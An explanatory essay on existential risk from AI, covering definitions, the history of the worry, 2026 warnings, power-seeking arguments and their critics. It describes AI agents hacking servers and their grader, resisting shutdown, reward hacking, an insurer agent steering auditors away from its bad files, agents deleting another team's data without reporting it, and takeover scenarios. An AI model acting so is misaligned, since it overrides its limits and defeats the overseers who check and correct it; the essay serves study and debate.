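# Could AI become an existential threat if it is developed wrongly? The case beyond science-fiction takeover

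## What counts as an existential threat?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or the ways people build and use them, cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines dominating humanity, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener in the mid-twentieth century, to the philosophers and computer scientists who have studied it systematically since about 2000. The paper also distinguishes decisive risk, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up until society collapses. Both are much more severe than "a great deal of damage", and most of the vocabulary exists to mark that difference.

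### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how severely. A harm is endurable if its victims can recover or cope, as after a car theft, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects, as in a fatal crash. An existential risk threatens humankind as a whole with terminal harm, an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) kept the core of this definition but made explicit that the harm must fall on all, or almost all, future generations.

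Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put it more briefly. An existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", in the wording that Convergence Analysis, in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes from his book, along with his remark that the focus on humanity does not exclude the value of animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a dystopia from which there is no recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw similar lines for AI in particular:

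- Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions would fall short of it. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an argument for extinction needs some further mechanism that reaches the survivors.
- Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. What they rebuild need not look like today's world.
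- Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good the ability to steer civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it.

Permanent disempowerment is the least obvious existential threat, because nobody need die and people might even grow richer. The argument for including it is that a society that can still change course can undo a bad law or remove a cruel ruler, though often late and after terrible harm. If it loses this ability for good, it has to live with whatever the powers in charge do, even centuries later when circumstances have changed. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord compared humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, a fairly intelligent species that is nonetheless at the mercy of humans, even for its survival.

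Not everyone will accept that loss of control is a catastrophe in itself. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, prefers to measure catastrophe by lost value. On that measure, the replacement of humans as the dominant species need not be a disaster, provided their successors share the intelligence and sentience that make human lives matter. By this reasoning, permanent disempowerment would be existential only if the resulting world were far worse than the one people would otherwise have had. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves acknowledge that their classification involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Still, anyone who is relaxed about disempowerment needs to be quite confident that the new arrangement would be good and stay good, since no human could correct it.

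### Why permanence carries the weight

Bostrom explains the emphasis on permanence with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that leaves survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors could still have a long history ahead of them. By Bostrom's rough estimate, if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, that history would contain 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each.

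One can doubt the sum and still accept the concept of an existential threat. Greaves points out that ethicists disagree about how bad it is, or whether it is bad at all, if future people never come to exist. People may well agree that a lasting worldwide tyranny would be an enormous loss, even if they doubt that early extinction would be.

Four cases show how the test works. A financial crash can ruin millions of households, but economies recover, and Bostrom listed even major global recessions among the endurable dangers. A regional war can be far worse, but he judged that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, for example, might destroy the cities it hit without permanently thwarting humankind's potential. A world dictatorship that its subjects can overthrow is not existential either, however cruel; he put "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" in the endurable class, while insisting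 that endurable does not mean acceptable. If the same dictatorship could use surveillance to find and crush every revolt, for ever, daily life under it might be no worse than before, but it would be an existential catastrophe because its subjects and their descendants could never escape it.

A dictatorship that will last and one that will fall may look identical on the day they take power. Greaves imagines a totalitarian takeover of the world, aided by AI, that seems very likely to last. An observer shortly afterwards could not be certain that it would, and so could not be certain that an "existential catastrophe" had occurred if the term refers to what actually happens in the long run. She explores defining the term instead by expected value, roughly the value of the possible futures weighted by how likely each is. A takeover that made a good future very improbable would then count as an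 existential catastrophe immediately, even if the regime later happened to fall.

Permanence also rules out the usual way of managing dangerous technology, which is to learn from disasters. Ord told Fitch that people usually learn what went wrong by sifting through the ashes, but after an existential catastrophe there is no next time in which to apply the lesson. Because there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk, there is reason to take indirect evidence seriously. That evidence also needs careful handling, because there will be no series of outcomes to correct a bad inference.

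### Agents, superintelligence and alignment

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts through tools or accounts, such as a web browser or an email account. It does not need to be conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki contrast a system that gives one answer and stops with one that decides its next step, carries it out, checks the result and continues, without a person approving each step. They attribute this autonomy to the whole set-up, not to the model alone. The same model can answer questions in a chat window at one company and place orders with suppliers at another.

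Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence, which Kasirzadeh describes as having capabilities comparable to human intelligence. The traditional arguments about existential risk mostly concern these two kinds of AI, but none of the three endpoints is defined in terms of them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system of limited ability can matter a great deal if many institutions rely on it or if it occupies a critical position. A highly capable system that only produces text has fewer direct ways to act, though people may act on what it produces.

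Alignment is the degree to which a system follows the wishes of the people it ought to serve. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, break the task into steps. The person in charge has to work out what she wants and convey it to the system, which then has to turn the goal into the right actions. Any of these steps can go wrong. In one of their examples, a developer wants his software to screen job applications without racial bias, so he removes race from the data. The software still reproduces the bias in earlier hiring because it finds correlates of race, such as names and addresses.

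Korinek and Balwit's other developer, Mark, builds a recommendation system to maximise the time and attention that users give to a social network. It succeeds, but it also sharply increases political polarisation. Mark finds out and does not change course. Korinek and Balwit say that Ted's software lacks direct alignment (alignment with the operator), while Mark's lacks social alignment (alignment with society, taking into account everyone the system affects).

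Calling a system "aligned" is therefore incomplete. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that one has to add for whom, to what degree and by what standard. The paper borrows the term "principal" from economics, where it means someone who hands a task to another. An AI system's principal might be the company that owns it, the person using it, or someone who never chose it and has to live with its decisions. A system can perform almost perfectly, in full view of its overseers, and still serve some of these people at the expense of the rest. LaCroix concludes that alignment raises questions of governance as well as engineering. Ted's software had an engineering problem, because it would have failed even if everyone had agreed on what it should do.

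Companies, markets, states and other social institutions can also be misaligned, meaning that their results drift away from what people want. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation software measures this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Each step loses some of what the user cared about, even if nobody breaks a rule or disobeys an instruction. The paper therefore argues that an AI system perfectly aligned with the organisation operating it can still lead to bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions.

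### The chain from cause to failed recovery

Biased hiring and political polarisation are real harms, but they are far from an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that getting from one to the other requires a chain of separate claims: that something involving AI causes serious effects in the world, that those effects spread widely, that the people and institutions that would normally stop them fail to do so, and that humanity then fails to recover. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg had earlier divided extinction risks similarly in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, asking how each starts to cause damage, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. They paired these stages with defences: prevention before the damage begins, response before it becomes global, and resilience if it does.

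The division matters because evidence for one link is not evidence for the others. If a fault in AI software that controls part of an electricity network caused a blackout, investigators might establish the cause beyond doubt. Whether the blackout would then disable telephones, hospitals and food deliveries would depend on back-up supplies and on how tightly these services are coupled. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models in which failures cascade from one network to another, but they add that applying the models to real infrastructure requires evidence about its actual dependencies and protections. Even if the failure did cascade, engineers might still isolate the fault. If they could not, and the breakdown became worldwide, someone arguing for irreversible collapse would still have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, and showing that they had failed to do so by a particular date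 would not be enough. Bostrom also thinks a plausible story of permanent collapse needs this explanation, because he would expect a civilisation to rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war.

Permanent disempowerment happens through a different chain of events, which need not include a disaster. People transfer important decisions to AI systems, their practical influence shrinks, and eventually they have no realistic way to get it back. When this happens step by step, it is usually called gradual disempowerment. Delegation alone is weak evidence of permanent disempowerment, because people often delegate and keep the power to dismiss whoever they delegated to. One would also have to show that people have lost this power in practice, for instance because no workable alternative remains or nobody still has the skills to do the job, and that they could not regain it.

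Sienicki and Sienicki put the two routes into one piece of probability accounting. Let *p* be the probability of an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Let *Q* be the probability that humanity, given such a catastrophe, avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment alike. Let *r* be the probability of reaching one of those endpoints without any such catastrophe. Then

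total existential risk = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*

The formula comes without estimates and is a way to add up the risk rather than a forecast. Some invented numbers show why it is useful. If *p* is 10% and *Q* is 95%, the catastrophe route contributes 0.5%. If *r* is 1%, the total is 1.5%, and two thirds of it comes from futures without a great disaster. Showing that civilisation could recover from almost any AI accident would therefore remove most of the 0.5% but leave the 1% unchanged. An experiment in which an AI system behaves dangerously is evidence about a possible cause, and how much it should change the total depends on what one believes about spread, intervention and recovery.

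## Why is the danger described as more than a film-style takeover?

The fear that machines might displace people is about a century older than the best-known films about AI, and it first concerned a much slower process. In the film version, a machine becomes conscious, turns on the people who built it and quickly defeats them unless someone switches it off first. Some researchers do still expect a sudden catastrophe.

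### From Butler to the Terminator

In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, titled "Darwin among the Machines", Samuel Butler argued, half in jest, that machines, bred by people, were developing far faster than any animal had, and that humans would eventually stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans. He thought the machines would probably treat people well, since they would need people to feed and repair them. Butler called for a war against the machines, and added that if people found this impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun.

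Alan Turing mentioned Butler when he predicted in a 1951 lecture that machines would eventually take control. Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay was more specific about the cause. He wrote that if people start a machine that works too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. He imagined a machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game. If the rules for winning do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the country does not survive. An Associated Press report, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), summarises Wiener as warning that machines would seek their own objectives, but in the essay the trouble comes from objectives that people supplied.

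In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good added the idea that machine intelligence could improve at runaway speed. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

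Good also advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL runs a spaceship and kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. The last astronaut shuts it down by hand. HAL shows no obvious hatred and seems to be protecting the mission, which is fairly close to Wiener's worry. In the cruder *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer instantly concludes that all humans are a threat, starts a nuclear war and sends robots to hunt the survivors. The 1991 sequel added that its operators panicked and tried to switch it off when it became self-aware.

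### The slower scenarios

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did the most to make the subject an academic one. In his best-known thought experiment, a system with the goal of making paper clips destroys humanity because people and their planet are useful material, not because it hates them. But the book kept much of the speed of a film-style takeover. Bostrom took seriously the possibility that one system would improve itself rapidly, hide its intentions while weak, and then gain a lead nobody could contest.

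Two public appeals followed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Veiga reports that more than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The statement did not explain how AI could cause extinction, so readers had to imagine that for themselves, and many already knew the version in *The Terminator*.

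Researchers had meanwhile described other routes to catastrophe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wrote that catastrophe would probably not come from a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators. He expected AI to make society better at pursuing whatever it can measure. Police forces might get very good at reducing reported crime, for example, without preventing more of it, and people would gradually lose the ability to notice and correct the difference. The essay also describes systems that have learned to seek influence and break free of human control during a crisis, so the gradual decline may still end abruptly.

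In 2021, Andrew Critch described a network of automated companies that trade mostly with one another and eventually can't be stopped, even though none of the machines has gone rogue. Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk followed in 2024. Early in 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argued that people could permanently lose their influence as AI replaces human work in many small steps, each sensible on its own. The argument resembles the one in Butler's letter, but it uses economics instead of satire.

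Some researchers still argue for the sudden scenario alongside the newer ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation long associated with the sudden version, still holds that view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports its research scientists' view that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe.

### The warnings of September 2026

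On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly, saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) dates the month's alarm from this resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and putting the risk within a decade at more than 10% (Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*).

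Then, on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In January, he had published a long essay on AI's risks while criticising the exaggerated language of "doomerism", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going further than he had in January. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This is an early form of Good's feedback loop. The second was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

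Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated the damage from this film-like takeover at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $900 billion would be less than 1% of the world's annual economic output, and nowhere near an existential catastrophe. He feared that the damage would keep growing as the systems improved.

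His plan has three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because coordination between competitors can be illegal.
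- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei was not asking for a halt. He thought the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he now thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Ma reports that Altman agreed about the need to slow down.

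Journalists then had to explain how AI could actually kill everyone. On NPR, Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, asked whether it could happen and, if so, how. Even Coxon struggled with this. He wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to a second AP article, by Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan, which appeared as ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Between them, the two AP articles and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described at least seven:

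1. People use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.
2. AI sets off a nuclear war, for instance by manipulating governments into conflict.
3. A rogue system cripples the infrastructure that supplies food, energy and communications.
4. A superintelligence that improves itself escapes human control.
5. Models act without permission, coordinate with one another and evade oversight, and humans die out as a result.
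6. A rogue system centralises power in a way that brings down civilisation.
7. A system turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories.

In the last five, AI systems escape human control and do the damage themselves. Four of these read as sudden takeovers, but the centralisation of power could take years. This sorting is rough because the articles seldom say how fast anything happens. Weapons and nuclear war would also be sudden, but the AP reporters emphasise the role of people. They write that many AI researchers are less afraid of AI agents deciding to end humanity than of nations or groups using AI to wipe out their enemies. Even in the bioweapon scenario they take from the research organisation RAND, humans oversee and carry out the attack.

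None of the seven describes people gradually losing influence while every system works as intended. Axios mentions that some people count humanity's loss of control over society as "doom", but its scenarios all start with a weapon or a rogue machine. The slower scenarios had been getting more attention from researchers since 2019 but had hardly appeared in the news.

### Why the film version misleads

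The film version depends on a conscious, hostile machine. The researchers' arguments require neither consciousness nor hostility, because a system can do great harm by pursuing the wrong goal effectively. Axios reassured readers that experts generally agree today's chatbots "aren't plotting to end the world". That addresses the threat in *The Terminator*, but not the danger from Wiener's war-planning machine, which has no plot against anybody, or from Critch's companies, which are only trying to make money.

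It also makes the danger easy to dismiss. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told AP that the doomsday arguments are unsound. He called them "sci-fi", attractive to "a certain childish style of thinking" and useful to AI companies for recruiting. Calling an idea science fiction does little to refute it, since H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, decades before any existed. But his criticism is reasonable when applied to anyone who predicts extinction but cannot say how it would happen, and Coxon's admission shows that this is a real weakness.

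The better scenarios of slower harm make claims that anyone can check over time, for instance about whether governments still depend on the taxes and work of ordinary people. A takeover by a system that hides its intentions until the last moment would offer fewer such warnings. A sceptic might object that replacing a vivid scenario with a vague one only makes the claim harder to refute. That would be a fair criticism of slower scenarios that were too vague to check.

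Axios lists kill switches first among ways to lower the risk. In the interview that Ma describes, Coxon said that a kill switch would probably work on many AI systems for now, but that there are a lot of switches and a swarm spreading across the internet might escape them. In the slower scenarios, the switches may work perfectly, but people may depend too heavily on the systems to turn them off. For example, AI systems might schedule a port's ships, direct its cranes and clear its customs forms, ten years after the people who did this work left. The manager could turn the systems off at any time, but by the afternoon nothing would be moving. If the same were true of the power companies, the banks and the tax office, a country could have off switches for every machine and no practical way to use them. Testing whether a model resists shutdown matters a great deal for the sudden scenarios, but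 it would not detect this dependence.

### Has the framing become too wide, or too grim?

Some critics reject the whole story. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. He has a point about September 2026, when the loudest warnings came from people who worked, or had just stopped working, at the companies building the systems. But Butler, Wiener and Good had nothing to sell, and the industry's motives don't determine whether their arguments are sound. Franzen is less worried about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to "oppress, hurt and kill" others. His objection applies only to the takeover story, because if the oppressors could never be removed, the result would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe.

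Others object that the wider framing stretches the word "existential" to cover ordinary harms. They accept that biased software, unemployment and propaganda are serious, but argue that societies have lived through all of them and that calling them existential makes them sound as grave as extinction. The word does get used loosely. Axios notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, so two people who quote the same probability may be talking about different events.

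The test of permanence answers most of this criticism. Widespread unemployment does not pass it, but an irreversible loss of people's bargaining power would. *Gradual Disempowerment* at least tries to argue that such a loss could happen. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest, and probably safer, claim that the harms of existing AI are risk factors, which may make other existential dangers more likely or harder to handle. It does not call the harms themselves existential. The critics are still right that a wider framing brings a heavier burden of proof. A slower scenario gives people more chances to notice and change course, so anyone who proposes one has to explain why people would not do so.

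The opposite objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. In June 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats distraction as one of the main popular objections to the subject. This objection assumes that the two worries compete for attention, which can be tested.

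Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether stories about extinction make people less concerned about AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in April 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Some participants saw news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others read about its benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned people were about different dangers. If extinction stories do distract people, those who had just read them should have been less concerned about present harms.

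Headlines about catastrophic AI risks raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones, so that worry had plenty of room to fall if the headlines had been a strong distraction.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that ordinary readers can hold only one fear about AI at a time. It is weaker evidence about institutions. A few headlines are little exposure compared with a month like September 2026, and survey participants can worry about two things at once without giving anything up. A parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill has to choose, as does a foundation with a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to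 political agendas, funding and regulation. It discusses the experiments alongside the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Settling that dispute would require tracking which bills, grants and investigations went ahead and which lost out.

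## How could a machine with no ill will be dangerous?

The usual answer starts from the claim that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom treated intelligence as skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and argued that more or less any level of it could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. For example, if an engineer reversed the sign of a chess program's scoring rule, the program would search just as deeply and have the same chess knowledge, but it would use both to lose.

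The thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that dangerous goals are likely or that developers will choose badly. But it does mean we cannot assume that any sufficiently clever machine would realise that harming people is wrong and therefore refrain. For example, a system could predict people's moral judgements perfectly and use the predictions only to write more persuasive advertisements.

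### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate goals are useful for many different final goals. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps its present goal, and has more money and computing power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot ordered to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In this literature, "seeking" power means choosing actions that bring more of it, whether or not the system has anything like a desire for it.

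A toy calculation shows why most goals could give a system reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose a system can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* others. If its goal is picked at random, so that each outcome is equally likely to rank highest, staying on is the better choice for *n*/(*n* + 1) of all goals. That is 75% when *n* is 3 and 99% when *n* is 99. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

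The calculation assumes a system that plans ahead and has many options. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that continued operation and extra resources could help a system achieve its goals, but this depends on the system and its constraints, and it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power. Staying on would not help a translation program do its task, for example, because the task ends once it has translated the sentence it was given.

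### Why the intended goal is hard to give

This matters mainly because developers cannot reliably give a system the goal they intend. They can fail in two ways.

The first way this could happen is that developers reward the wrong thing. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

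The second is subtler because a system can learn the wrong goal even from the right reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a clear example in 2022. They trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so training could not have distinguished between the two goals.

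Bostrom's paper clip machine shows how these steps combine. It is extremely capable and has the trivial goal of making paper clips, a pairing that orthogonality allows. It gathers resources and resists shutdown because both lead to more paper clips. Its designers forgot to include the other things they cared about. The example is deliberately absurd, and a reader could easily object that no company would give a machine such a simple goal with no limits on how to pursue it.

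An insurer might put an AI agent in charge of customer complaints. The insurer cannot measure fairness directly, so it rewards the agent for the share of complaints closed within two days. At first this works well, because the agent answers faster. Then the agent starts asking customers for one more document and closing the file when they don't reply, as often happens. Its score rises, and the pleased managers give it more of the work. A few auditors still call customers and reopen files, which lowers the score. If the agent also schedules the auditors, it can raise the score by sending them to the easy files.

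Nothing in this story involves malice, and an insurer can survive it. But moving the auditors is different in kind from asking for the document, because it makes managers less likely to notice that the measure is bad and correct it. The agent did this, like everything else, because it raised the score. The existential argument is that much more capable agents, with much more authority, might do the same to institutions that matter far more than a complaints department.

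### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely that is. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans. He broke the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

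| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
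| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (say, more than $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Each figure assumes that the previous premises hold, so the 40% for premise 5 is the chance that AI disempowers humanity in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by grabbing power and people have presumably noticed.

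The total changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. Someone who thinks alignment will be fairly easy might lower premise 3 from 40% to 10%, which cuts the total to 1.3%, while raising it to 80% because alignment looks very hard gives 10.3%. Premise 6 is already at 95%, so raising it would barely change the total, but a reader who agrees with Greaves that humanity's successors might lead lives just as valuable could lower it to 50%, which gives 2.7%. In late 2026, with companies competing to sell AI agents, premise 2 is hardly in doubt and premise 1 looks close to settled. Setting both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9%.

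Carlsmith did not put much weight on the exact figure. His low-end and high-end estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also worried that the result might depend on how he had divided the argument, because a long series of uncertain premises tends to produce a small number. So he tried again with three premises instead of six. This also came to about 5%, but he did not consider it much of a check because he was already so used to thinking in terms of the six. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

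Even the higher figure covers only some of the risk, because Carlsmith left out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people or misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

### Müller and Cannon: one word, two meanings

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its supporters claim that AI will surpass humans and escape their control, they mean general intelligence, the full range of what human minds can do. When they claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. General intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, so a machine that had it might abandon a goal such as making paper clips.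 A machine without this ability lacks something humans have, so there is little reason to assume that it would outwit them at everything. On either reading, they conclude, one of the two claims fails.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström defended the standard argument in the same year. The central reply is that a system could examine its goals and still keep them. Examining a goal requires a standard to judge it by, and the system's standards may be what went wrong. Most parents who reflect at length on why they love their own children more than other people's, for example, will still love their own just as much. A system also does not need every human ability to be dangerous. One that is better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion could do serious harm even if it were worse than them at reflecting on the purpose of life.

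The reply seems correct but incomplete. Carlsmith's version of the argument barely depends on the disputed word, since it requires only systems that beat humans at certain tasks. Still, Müller and Cannon have identified a real gap. Orthogonality shows that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible, but it gives no reason to think such a machine is likely, particularly when developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, and then train them again to behave well. Any reason to think it likely has to come from premise 3, where evidence about real systems matters more than conceptual analysis. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, but they deny that this damage has anything to do with superintelligence.

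### Thorstad: how much power, and from what evidence?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the second step. It is fairly easy to show that some power is useful for many goals, but the argument for existential risk requires the much stronger claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Similarly, money is useful for almost any human purpose, but very few people rob banks to get it.

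He does not think the mathematics closes the gap either. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he examines the leading formal results, including those of Turner and colleagues, and finds that they fall well short of supporting the conclusion people draw from them. The toy calculation above shows part of the problem, because it gave the system a random goal and developers do not choose goals at random. If they reward a system for switching off when asked, "off" no longer has the same chance of ranking first as each of the other 99 outcomes, and the 99% figure no longer applies. Staying on to keep options open is also much less than taking over the world.

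His critics have some answers. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar tendencies appear in many kinds of decision-making that are far from optimal, so the results do not depend on a perfectly rational machine. Developers do not choose goals at random, but they select for systems that can do difficult things, and such systems may benefit more from resources and freedom of action than a system with an average goal would. Premise 5 also concerns power-seeking in aggregate, so it could hold without any single system aiming at world domination, if thousands of them each took a little more power than they should and nobody could take it back.

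These answers cast some doubt on Thorstad's conclusion, but they don't really meet his demand for positive evidence that the power-seeking would go that far. The lack of evidence is most obvious for premise 5. Someone who found him persuasive and put premises 4 and 5 at 10% each, leaving Carlsmith's other numbers alone, would get a total of 0.2%, about 26 times lower than the original estimate. Nobody has data that would settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

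### Cheating in tests

For a long time there was little evidence to argue about. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. The evidence from 2026 is much richer. Most of it concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score without doing the job, as the boat in the lagoon did in an early case.

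On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in safety tests. It includes results for 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. The company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan tested the agents in 25 scenarios across 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times. It counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated the goal's purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

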